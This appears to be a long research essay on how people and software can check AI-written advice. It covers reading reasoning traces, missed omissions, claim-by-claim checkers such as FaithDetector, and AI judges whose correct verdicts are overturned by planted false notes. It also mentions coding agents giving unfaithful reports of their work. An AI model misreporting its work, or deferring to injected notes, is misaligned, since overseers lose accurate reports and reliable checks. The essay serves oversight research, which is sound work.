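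There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the full reasoning trace of DeepSeek R1, the model that had produced the answer. The third saw the answer and a summary of that trace in under 250 words, which is close to what users of the leading commercial models get. The fourth read an argument for the answer, and the fifth read arguments for and against it, all written afterwards by a different model.

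The main measure was *false trust*, the share of answers a user judged correct that were in fact wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
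| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

False trust was highest with the answer alone, which makes it look as if any explanation protects the reader. But the measure also depends on how many right answers people accept. Because half the answers were wrong,

false trust = wrong accepted / (right accepted + wrong accepted)

False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 54.2 / (60.4 + 54.2), or 47.3%, when people saw the answer alone. With the full trace, it was 54.0 / (75.0 + 54.0), or 41.9%. It fell because people accepted more of the right answers; they rejected hardly any more of the wrong ones.

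The catch rate was therefore 46% both with the answer alone and with the full trace. If d and s are both 0.46, the value of r makes no difference, so persuading every overseer to read the trace would catch no more errors. It would, however, lead them to reject less good advice. Participants rejected 40% of the right answers when they saw only the answer, and 25% when they saw the trace.

Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", which seems too harsh a description of the traces. Text that only persuades should raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. The one-sided argument did this, but the trace raised acceptance only of right answers, so the description fits the argument better.

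Only the people who read arguments for and against caught more than half of the wrong answers (53%). This is the paper's main finding, and it depends on very few judgments. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers. People who saw the answer alone accepted 54.2% of them, and people who read arguments for and against accepted 46.9%, a difference of about seven judgments. A rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent gives a 95% interval from 7 points worse than the answer alone to 21 points better. The true uncertainty is larger because each person judged four wrong answers, so the judgments were not independent.

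Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences. They write in their introduction that traces and one-sided arguments "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone, but in their table it fell. People accepted more right answers when they saw the trace or the one-sided argument, and by the same rough calculation, chance would not easily explain these increases, though both results are borderline. Chance could explain every other difference from the answer-alone group.

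Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the real traces and 83% of the one-sided arguments, even though the model that wrote the arguments had played no part in producing the answer. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but they judged more answers correctly when they didn't (67%, compared with 56%). Confusing traces seem to have made participants more wary, and a summary that tidied up the trace could remove that effect.

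### Missing steps are hard to see

Park, Deng and colleagues tested whether people notice faults in the reasoning itself in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025). They showed each of 800 online workers a picture and a description of a social situation, an AI verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. Some people read sound reasoning, while others read reasoning in which the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

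| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but must already know what should be there to find a missing step. If the supplier memo gives a 35% chance of failure and omits the bank loan, nothing on the page looks wrong. Some of the 39% may also have been guessing, since about one reader in six reported an error in sound reasoning. Missing steps were the most common fault in ordinary use. Park and colleagues collected unaltered reasoning from six models, and GPT-5.2 found omissions in 56 to 68% of it.

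People who missed a planted fault agreed with the verdict about as much as those who had read sound reasoning (4.08 against 4.21). People who noticed the fault agreed less (3.30). Park and colleagues say these results don't show that agreeing with the verdict caused readers to miss the fault. The order of the questions may also have contributed to the difference, because participants reported errors before rating their agreement, and someone who had just found an error had a fresh reason to disagree.

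People who didn't notice a fault in the reasoning kept almost all their confidence, though that confidence may have been why they missed the fault. When a step was missing, 27.5% of participants both failed to notice and gave a high rating for agreement or trust, about twice the share for contradictions or invented details.

The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. When it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", 40.5% of readers reported an error, compared with 50.4% when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps". Those figures appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Agreement and trust hardly changed. An overseer may therefore check a confidently worded memo less closely without finding it more convincing.

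All these rates are probably higher than in ordinary reading, because the researchers asked everyone directly whether there was an error.

### When checking is easier than solving

In one recent experiment, people found nearly every planted error when the reasoning was laid out plainly, but far fewer with some other layouts. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and some contained a single planted error. Participants picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time when the reasoning ran plainly from step to step, but 57.1% of the time when it began with a plan and then carried it out.

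More participants preferred the version with a plan (26% against 22%). They also more often reported errors in it that weren't there (19.2% against 7.7%). But with 50 participants, those rates correspond to five and two false alarms out of 26, which is weak evidence. The difference in how often participants found real errors is stronger evidence.

Readers of the plain version probably did so much better than Palod's participants because they could check the steps. Anyone can redo a short sum, but a high-school graduate who can't solve an integral usually can't check the solution either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI advice only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided.

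Showing the reasoning should therefore help readers catch a conclusion that doesn't match it more than it helps them catch a wrong estimate. It takes a minute to check whether the supplier memo's conclusion matches its own recommendation to hire a second supplier. Checking whether 35% is the right estimate could take almost as long as producing it. Of these experiments, Park's comes closest to testing for a mismatch, because its contradictions included conclusions that the earlier steps didn't support. About seven readers in ten noticed an error.

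Intelligence professionals also did better on a task they could check when they saw more detail. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a National Intelligence University monograph, describes experiments from before chatbots were common. In one, analysts trained in satellite imagery counted four-door cars in four blurry images with help from what they believed was an AI system. The system's counts were really random numbers centred on the true count. Some analysts saw one count, while others saw counts from six models and a table of statistics for choosing between them.

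The analysts who saw the table had an average error of 3.9, compared with 6.1 for those who saw one number, and they stayed no closer to the AI's count. The table contained no real information about the cars, so it can't have helped by explaining anything. Perhaps having to choose between six counts made people look at the image more carefully. But only 47 of the 75 analysts finished.

In a second experiment, 124 current and former staff of an American intelligence agency counted mistakes in written passages. Hood let half of them choose how much detail to see. About two-thirds of that half chose the single number, and people who had a choice did as well with the single number as with the table. Hood recommends giving analysts this choice. But 89% of the people with a choice finished the task and only 45% of those without one did, so the two groups were no longer comparable by the end.

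### Evidence without a verdict

Another approach is to show the evidence and withhold the AI's conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Participants judged whether single sentences from an AI's answers were factually accurate. An AI assistant had searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and given a rating with a level of confidence. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 70 people. Their main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, and the assistant rated about 60% of them correctly.

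Accuracy improved overall only when people saw the search results and quotations without the assistant's reasoning or rating. When the hidden rating was right, these people were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people with no help. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people with no help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the assistant's reasoning and rating raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but lowered it to significantly below the unaided level when the assistant was wrong.

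Jain and colleagues point out that the assistant may have found good evidence even when it drew the wrong conclusion. Its conclusion then doesn't follow from its analysis, and readers who see only the analysis can draw a better one. Withholding the conclusion would help much less if the assistant had left out important evidence, as when a memo omits the two lost customers.

In a later round, the unaided accuracy of participants from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. On the difficult sentences, evidence alone no longer helped them, and the full display with rating and confidence made them do worse.

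How easily people can reach the evidence also matters. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could open the evidence on the same screen as the claim. They judged the AI's output well whichever explanation they saw, and relied less on its advice when they used the evidence. But they chose when to use the evidence, so they may have used it because they already doubted the advice.

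People take longer to decide when the recommendation is withheld. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether a theme, such as a category of objects, was present in a set of 16 words. Those who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation. Overall accuracy was about the same.

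The recommendation did change which errors people made. Benk and Miller separated two things that accuracy combines. Sensitivity is how well someone tells real themes from false ones, and the threshold is how much evidence they need before saying yes. If H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F the share of false ones, and Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, then

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)
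threshold = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Someone who accepts 69% of real themes and 31% of false ones has a sensitivity of about 1 and a threshold of about 0. Someone who accepts 84% of real themes and 50% of false ones is equally good at telling them apart, so their sensitivity is also about 1, but they accept themes more readily, which lowers their threshold to about −0.5.

Compared with having no help, a recommendation lowered the threshold for saying yes by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias". But people were already very reluctant to say yes, with a baseline threshold of 1.16, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is harmful depends on which is worse, a wrong yes or a wrong no. An investigator who needs less evidence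 to name a suspect will accuse more innocent people, and a manufacturer who needs less evidence to call a supplier safe will sign more bad contracts.

### Arguments for and against

Experiments that show people arguments for both sides have had conflicting results. Jain's team gave people one full argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This didn't help people when the assistant's own rating was right or hurt them when it was wrong, and the researchers suspect that people may have ignored the arguments.

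*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives a more favourable result. People judged claims about COVID-19 before and after either a debate between AI systems or a session with a single AI adviser. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among people who started with mainstream beliefs, it raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while the single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. A later experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), also found that debate helped human judges.

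The quality of the objections may partly explain the disagreement. Palod's paper reprints the two-sided text for an integral that the AI had solved correctly. The case against the solution is that the solver might have misapplied a symmetry property or made an error in integration by parts. Those doubts would apply to many similar problems, whether or not the solution was correct. The manufacturer could investigate a specific objection to the supplier memo, such as "the bank may refuse to renew the loan in March", but not a general one like "forecasts can be wrong". In a debate with several turns, one side can also answer a weak objection from the other. None of these experiments compared specific objections with general ones, so this explanation is a guess.

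Two-sided displays may also look better in experiments than they would at work, because half the answers Palod's participants saw were wrong. Suppose an adviser is wrong only 5 times in 100 and people respond to each display as Palod's participants did. Compared with the full trace, arguments for and against would help people catch about 0.4 more of the five bad answers but lead them to reject about seven more of the 95 good ones. That is roughly 20 good answers lost for each extra bad one caught. People would probably adapt to a more reliable adviser, but a display that always includes arguments against the advice could still lead them to reject too many good answers.

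Some designs go further and drop the recommendation. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes "evaluative AI", in which the system presents evidence for and against each possible outcome without choosing one. The manufacturer would get a page on using this supplier alone and a page on adding a second one, with no recommendation. This would remove the risk of a mismatch, but also much of the reason for asking an adviser.

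### Deciding before seeing the advice

Overseers can also reach their own view before they see the AI's. Methods like this interrupt automatic acceptance, so researchers call them cognitive forcing. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

The classic test with AI advice is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. As *AI Watchdog* summarises it, explanations reduced people's bias towards the AI less reliably than withholding information or making people commit to a judgment first, at least in single decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often found the most effective versions of these methods frustrating or cumbersome. This would matter in an office where people can choose not to use them.

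Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three such methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In another experiment it cites, people shown part of the AI's solution were less likely to rely on wrong answers than people shown no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better still. So withholding information is not always the best way to make people think.

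The method can also make people reject good advice. *ContextBuddy* (2025), which describes a tool for analysts who investigate computer intrusions, warns that delaying a recommendation may lead experienced analysts to rely on it too little, because they may already distrust the AI.

A first judgment is useful only if the AI hasn't already shaped it. An analyst who has used a model to frame the question, sort the reports and suggest hypotheses may have no independent view to record. The CIA's planned AI coworkers would do some of this work before an analyst starts writing.

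An overseer who can't estimate the supplier's chance of failure could still decide in advance what would rule the supplier out. Before opening the memo, the manufacturer might write down that it will hire a second supplier if the chance of failure is above 32% or if any customer has left over late deliveries. This would fix the standard beforehand, as medical researchers do when they name a primary outcome before a trial. It would also prompt the manufacturer to look for a missing fact, which Park's readers found hard to notice. None of these experiments tested this version, so its value is uncertain.

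### Would expert overseers do better?

Palod's team deliberately chose people who couldn't verify the answers, and paid them 25 cents for each one they got right. An overseer may have bought motors for 20 years, have a lot at stake and be free to ask the AI questions. These differences are a serious objection to applying the results directly to overseers.

Palod's data support part of it. Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Those who said they knew the answer immediately also had to give it. When shown only the AI's answer, they judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with about 47% for everyone else. They did about as well with a summary (79%) but worse with the full trace (64%) or with arguments for and against (62%). Splitting 200 judgments by familiarity leaves small groups, so the ranking of the formats may be due to chance,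 but the advantage of knowing the subject is much larger.

Expertise doesn't remove every problem, however. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they required. The participants were all members of the public, so professionals might differ. Jain's more practised participants did worse with the assistant's full output than with no help. Expertise also didn't fully protect the clinicians in the SPIIN trial from spin.

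*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine people who knew reasoning models well, and eight said they reviewed the models' reasoning traces "sometimes" or "often". The researchers had picked them for their experience, so the result is weak evidence of what a busy official would do.

Hood's participants are the only intelligence professionals in these experiments, and the AI advice they received came from a random number generator. Dreslin and Baweja proposed interviewing analysts, but that would record the analysts' opinions rather than how many errors they caught.

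Being able to ask questions might matter more than expertise. Lim and colleagues ruled out follow-up questions so that everyone would judge the same text, and Palod's participants could not ask any either. A question is most useful when the answer leads to something the overseer can check. Suppose the manufacturer asks why customers left. If the system produces the customers' letters, the manufacturer can read them, but another fluent paragraph in favour of the supplier is only a further argument written after the fact. Palod's participants accepted the most wrong answers when they were shown that kind of text.

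## How software can compare a conclusion with its analysis

An overseer who won't read a twelve-page analysis can have a second AI system read it and send an alert if the conclusion claims more than the analysis supports. The second system has to find the passages that bear on each statement in the conclusion and judge whether they support it. The CIA's planned AI coworkers would do a related job, comparing drafts with tradecraft standards.

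### Checking one claim at a time

The usual procedure starts by splitting the text into claims small enough to be right or wrong on their own. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks scientific papers and stores each claim with its page number and the passage it came from. The checker then gathers evidence on the claim, judges how well the evidence supports it, and returns the claim, evidence and verdict together so a person can inspect them.

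The comparison depends heavily on the instructions for judging support. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, the prompt requires the model to preserve "all conditions, scale, dates, denominator and qualifications" and not to rely on its memory. A source that supports only one component of a claim counts as partial support. The model can also answer that the material is insufficient instead of calling an unproved claim false.

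Suppose the summary of the supplier memo reads: "The supplier is safe to use alone. The chance of failure is 35%, its audit is clean and its delivery record is good."

| Claim | What the analysis contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Safe to use alone | Advice to use it only alongside a second supplier | Contradicted |
| 35% chance of failure | 35% if the bank renews the loan, 70% if it does not | Partly supported |
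| Clean audit | A clean audit | Supported |
| Good delivery record | Four years of punctual deliveries, but two customers lost over late shipments | Partly supported |

A checker could wrongly pass the second claim because the figure 35% appears in the analysis. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) identifies two main faults in AI checkers. They sometimes treat fragments of evidence as full support, as in this example, or add requirements that nobody set, which produces false alarms.

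A checker with access to a reasoning trace can apply the same idea to it. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) labels an answer "reasoning reversal" if it departs from the reasoning's final conclusion, and "reasoning abandonment" if it ignores specific considerations in the reasoning. The method only compares the trace with the answer, so it can't detect post-hoc reasoning.

Checking an entire report against outside sources takes much more work than comparing its summary with its own analysis, which requires only the report itself. According to *DeepFact* (2026), one AI research report can contain hundreds of checkable statements, and a hard one can take an expert hours to check because the evidence is scattered across technical sources.

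### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which checks coding agents' work reports claim by claim. It uses GPT-6 Astra and receives the complete report and the conversation and tool records that preceded it. Its instructions follow the four types of error that the researchers had found in users' complaints. It labels each claim "faithful" or "unfaithful" and gives an excerpt, the evidence and a reason. The researchers withheld everything that happened after the report, so FaithDetector could not use the user's complaint to detect an error.

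The baseline was the same model, given the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both methods were run on 419 reports from ordinary sessions. The scoring covered the 2,356 claims, from 409 of those reports, that human annotators had been able to settle. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
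| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |

Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged (421 of 484 for FaithDetector). Precision is the share of flags that were correct (421 of 463). The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

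FaithDetector's F1 is 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones. The average of the two, called macro-F1, is 93.06%, nearly 13 points above the baseline's 80.42% (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 15.5 points). Most of the gain came from recall. For example, only FaithDetector flagged the false claim of "infinite scroll" mentioned earlier.

In one of its false alarms, FaithDetector flagged a report that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The command normally creates that file.

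The comparison doesn't show that the four types of error caused the improvement, because the baseline also had no set format for its answers. The researchers excluded claims they couldn't settle themselves, which may have been the hardest. They also wrote the annotations that served as the correct answers, and acknowledge that these could share errors with the detector. The scores may not carry over from coding to a memo about a supplier.

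Even a low rate of false alarms per claim adds up over a long report. FaithDetector wrongly flagged 2.2% of sound claims. If these errors are independent, a sound report with six claims has about a 13% chance of at least one false flag, and one with 100 claims has about a 90% chance. A checker for long advice would do better to examine the few claims in the conclusion than every sentence of the analysis.

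Claim-by-claim checking can also miss what a summary leaves out. If the supplier summary didn't mention deliveries, there would be no fourth claim to check, and the software would miss the two lost customers. Park and colleagues found that both AI models and human readers had the most trouble with omissions. The models detected 30 to 68% of missing steps in flawed reasoning, compared with 70 to 94% of contradictions.

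### Hiding the conclusion from the checker

In blind re-derivation, a checker reads the analysis with its conclusion removed and writes its own conclusion. A person or another model then compares the two conclusions. A checker that reads about the bank loan and the lost customers will probably mention both, so a summary that omits them will look different. Removing the conclusion takes some care because a twelve-page memo usually states it more than once.

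*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published version, a system that writes test questions about finance, law and other professional fields. One AI agent writes an analysis based on quotations from company filings and similar sources. A second agent receives the question and the quotations, but not the first agent's results, and works out its own. A third compares the two sets of results item by item and, where they differ, decides which agent made the error.

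One of the questions concerned a bank whose allowance for bad loans rose 33% in six months while its total lending grew 39%, so the allowance fell from 1.37% to 1.31% of loans. A reader might conclude from the 33% rise that the bank's loans had become riskier. An agent that works from the figures without seeing that conclusion has a good chance of noticing that the allowance fell relative to lending.

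The comparison exposed a fault in the original task in 5.9% of the finance candidates and 16.2% of the law candidates. These figures don't include the faults it missed. Two reviewers with finance backgrounds later examined 186 finished finance tasks, and the review confirmed substantive problems in 12, nine of which concerned unfair scoring rules. That is a good result, but the tasks had also passed several other checks. Chen and colleagues don't treat agreement between the analyses as proof, so the third agent also rechecks the evidence for false premises that both may share.

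Another system, *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), hides individual claims from the agent that checks them. One agent answers a question from a set of documents, a second turns the answer into small questions, and a third answers those using only the documents. The researchers penalized mismatches between the first and third agents' answers during training. This raised a small Llama model's average score from about 55% to 75% on two tests of whether its text agreed with its sources. The result supports the training method as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the answer.

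*B-CARE* (Sabbaghan and Caragea, 2026) isolated the effect of hiding the conclusion from the checker, on a simpler task. Several models labelled short texts as for, against or neutral on a subject such as vaccines. A checker then rated the evidence for each possible label, either with or without seeing the model's choice. The researchers used these ratings to rank the models' labels by how likely they were to be wrong, then measured the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label ranked above a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. The checker averaged 0.735 without seeing the model's choice and 0.710 when it saw it. It did better without seeing the choice in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and chance could not easily explain the difference in seven of them.

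Hiding the answer helped consistently but only slightly, and a short text about vaccines is much easier to judge than a long analysis. Two careful readers can also draw different conclusions from a long analysis without either being wrong, which would cause false alarms. Developers would first need to know how often a checker's own conclusions are sound. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) offers one way to measure this in medicine, with 284 questions based on the conclusions of 100 published reviews. None of these systems takes a finished memo, hides its conclusion and warns the reader if the checker reaches a different one, so the method is still mainly a proposal for checking AI advice.

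### Why most flags can be false

An overseer who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on how common faulty reports are as well as on the quality of the checker. Suppose, for illustration, that a checker gives the right verdict on 93% of faulty reports and 93% of sound ones. (This invented rate applies to whole reports and isn't the same measure as FaithDetector's macro-F1.) If a share p of all reports are faulty,

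share of flags that are correct = 0.93p / [0.93p + 0.07(1 − p)]

| Faulty reports per 1,000 | Faulty and flagged | Sound but flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 344 | 44 | 89% |
| 100 | 93 | 63 | 60% |
| 10 | 9 | 69 | 12% |

The rate in the first row is close to the rate of unfaithful work reports that Yang's team found. The last row might describe a much more reliable adviser. The checker is equally good in both cases, but in the last row there are so many sound reports that the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the real faults.

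A flag that is right 12% of the time can still be useful. An overseer who reads only the 79 flagged reports will read about nine of the ten faulty ones and can skip the other 921 reports. That means reading between eight and nine analyses for each faulty one, which is reasonable for million-dollar contracts but probably not for choosing office chairs.

A checker that flags reports less often raises fewer false alarms but misses more faulty reports. If one report in 100 were faulty, and the checker flagged 1% of sound reports and 70% of faulty ones, 41% of its flags would be correct. Dong (2026) found a similar trade-off in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, in which an AI auditor read scientific programs that each carried out one step of a larger problem. When Dong reworded the task to focus on that step, the auditor flagged fewer correct programs (36.0%, down from 68.7%) but also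 fewer defective ones (72.8%, down from 87.7%).

Some flags that look like false alarms are correct, though. In two other experiments, Dong read every flag on supposedly sound items and found that the auditor had spotted real defects in them.

### What a flag adds to the catch rate

Flags work by changing r, the chance that the overseer opens the analysis of a bad report:

r = q·f + (1 − q)·r₀

In this formula, q is the chance that the checker flags a bad report, f is the chance that the overseer opens a flagged report, and r₀ is the ordinary chance of opening a report. If q = 0.93 and overseers open eight flagged reports in ten (f = 0.8), then with the values from the original example (r₀ = 0.1, d = 0.6 and s = 0.05), r rises to 0.75 and the catch rate rises from 0.105 to 0.46.

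But f is unlikely to stay at 0.8 if almost nine flags in ten are false. If weeks of false alarms reduce it to 0.2, r is 0.19 and the catch rate is 0.16, even though the checker is as accurate as before.

Making each flag quick to check helps keep readers' attention. A reader can confirm or dismiss a flag in seconds if it quotes the sentence about the bank loan beside the bare "35%". The quotation should also raise d, the chance that a reader with the analysis open notices the fault, because the reader no longer has to search twelve pages. If d rises to 0.9 for flagged reports and f is 0.8, the catch rate is 0.69.

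Software can also rank reports by risk so that overseers can start with the riskiest and read as many as they have time for. When Sabbaghan and Caragea ranked labels this way, the riskiest 20% contained 41% of the errors, about twice as many as a random 20% would. Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to concentrate on the claims that determine what they will accept or deploy. In the supplier memo, software following that advice would flag the missing loan condition but not a wrong date in a footnote.

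Readers may also treat the absence of a flag as approval and stop opening unflagged reports. This hardly matters when q = 0.93, because few bad reports go unflagged. But if the checker flags only 30% of bad reports and f is 0.8, this habit lowers r from 0.31 to 0.24.

All these values of f are invented. Yang's team measured what FaithDetector flagged, and they note that its effect on readers' decisions remains untested.

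### Judges that abandon a correct verdict

An AI checker can find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four AI judges the full record of an agent's work and tools to inspect the result. They then added a false note to the judges' instructions. One version said that an expert had reviewed the work and was confident that some requirements were unmet. With the false note in its instructions, one judge queried a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had been transferred correctly, but still marked the agent's work as failed.

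Across five sets of tasks, such notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In about 70% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge reached the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. The Claude judges changed their verdicts somewhat more often when their investigations took more steps, perhaps partly because harder cases take longer.

Like a note from an expert, a memo's bottom line is a confident statement of what the checker ought to find. Brown and colleagues found that "definitely" moved the judge more than "might", and that even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

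They also tested several remedies on one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that notes corrected from 30% to 12%. A checklist that required evidence for each requirement reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned only to 16%.

Requiring evidence may work better if the judge can't revise it later. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to compare pairs of summaries. Rewriting one summary in a more confident tone moved 4 to 11% of verdicts in its favour. The effect grew to 8 to 14% when the judges had to consider accuracy, completeness and two other criteria first. It fell to 2% or less when they had to write down and lock their evidence before giving any verdict. The paper gives no confidence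 intervals, and larger models may behave differently. Blind re-derivation applies the same principle more strictly, because the checker commits to its own conclusion before seeing the original.

### Errors that writer and checker share

A checker is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the writer. If both models take "renewal is expected" to mean that the bank has agreed to renew the loan, the checker will pass a summary that doesn't mention that the conclusion depends on renewal. Hiding the conclusion from the checker wouldn't help, because it would misread the analysis in the same way.

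There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models, and models from the same developer, made substantially more similar mistakes. In one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a cheaper kind of model built for judging, and found that the language models also made nearly all of the cheaper model's confident errors.

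One possible remedy is to use a checker from another developer. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* on 30 pieces of code and text, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. A cheap reviewer from another developer did no better than the original model.

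*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that the errors of three leading models used as checkers overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. This is compatible with the 60% figure, because models may rarely fail on the same question but still tend to give the same wrong answer when they do. The low overlap suggests that a second checker would catch many of the faults the first one missed, though combining their flags also combines their false alarms.

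These overlaps compare one checker with another, but an overseer needs to know how often a checker misses the faults that a particular writer makes. Dong's experiment on scientific code comes closer to measuring this. The model that had written the programs flagged 46.9 percentage points fewer of the defective ones than an auditor from another company did. It also flagged half as many correct programs, so part of the gap may reflect a lower tendency to flag any program.

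### When the analysis itself is wrong

A comparison of the summary with the analysis can't detect that the supplier's accounts were two years old. Dong measured this limit in an experiment where each item had a report, a results file and a log of the program's run. Ordinary software traced every number in the report to its source. It flagged all 49 reports in which the three documents disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in all three.

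An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, and 21 of its objections correctly identified the fault. A model can sometimes detect an implausible result even when every document agrees on it. In a separate test on faulty data, rules written from the data's documentation caught 92 of 140 faults and the auditor caught 65. Together they caught 112, because each caught some that the other missed. The auditor flagged only 2.9% of the sound data. These results are a good reason to run both kinds of check, with software verifying whatever it can calculate or look up.

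The auditor was much weaker on general-purpose programs that had passed their visible tests. In one reading, it flagged about 11% of the defective programs. In eight readings combined, it flagged 30% of them, along with 16% of the correct programs. Many of the defects it missed seem to have involved behaviour the instructions didn't specify, so it had nothing to compare the program with.

The stale accounts would present a similar difficulty. If the memo gives their date, a checker instructed to consider the age of each source should flag them. If it doesn't, the checker needs permission to search for the current accounts, which is the slow, expensive kind of checking that *DeepFact* describes. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems with similar training may misinterpret such evidence in the same way, so a second model that reads the current accounts could still misjudge the supplier.

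## What a summary must keep for a reader to catch a bad conclusion

A good summary puts a few well-chosen facts from the analysis next to the conclusion, so readers can notice for themselves many of the mismatches a checker would look for after the summary is written. In the formula for the catch rate, this raises s, the chance of noticing a fault from the summary alone, which is the only chance most readers get.

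### Why the conclusion comes first

The US military calls the usual arrangement, with the conclusion first, "bottom line up front". An Army training text, *NCO Primary Leadership Subjects*, makes it the first of ten rules for correspondence and lists saving time as the main advantage of the Army's style. This arrangement suits busy readers because someone who stops after two sentences has at least read the recommendation, whereas the opening of a report that builds up to its conclusion might contain only background.

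In *Should the bottom line be up front?*, Bryan Garner, who writes about legal language, explains why putting the conclusion first works for a commander, who already knows the mission, the terrain and the stakes. He thinks other readers also need some context. A manufacturer who asks about an unfamiliar supplier and is told it is "safe to use alone" has little to compare that conclusion with.

There is little evidence that putting the main point first improves decisions. Suchan (1998), in *The Effect of High-Impact Writing on Decision Making*, gave staff at a medium-sized federal agency reports in either the agency's usual bureaucratic style or a "high-impact" style, which puts the main point first and uses plainer sentences. Readers of the high-impact reports did not make significantly better decisions. Suchan attributes this partly to the staff's expectations of how a report should look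 and what their jobs required. Because the two styles differed in several ways, the study can't isolate the effect of order.

It seems better to put the conclusion first, immediately followed by the facts most likely to make a reader doubt it. Some of the experiments on withholding advice suggest that people judge evidence better before they see a conclusion, but their participants had agreed to do the task. An official who stops reading halfway through a report that ends with its conclusion gets no advice.

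### One faulty conclusion in five formats

Suppose the supplier memo's conclusion contains all five kinds of mismatch: "You can rely on this supplier alone. It will deliver whatever motors you order." Each format below starts with those two sentences, and everything it adds accurately describes the analysis.

| Format | What follows the faulty conclusion |
|---|---|
| Bottom line alone | Nothing |
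| Probability and confidence | "Chance of failure this year: 35%. Confidence: moderate." |
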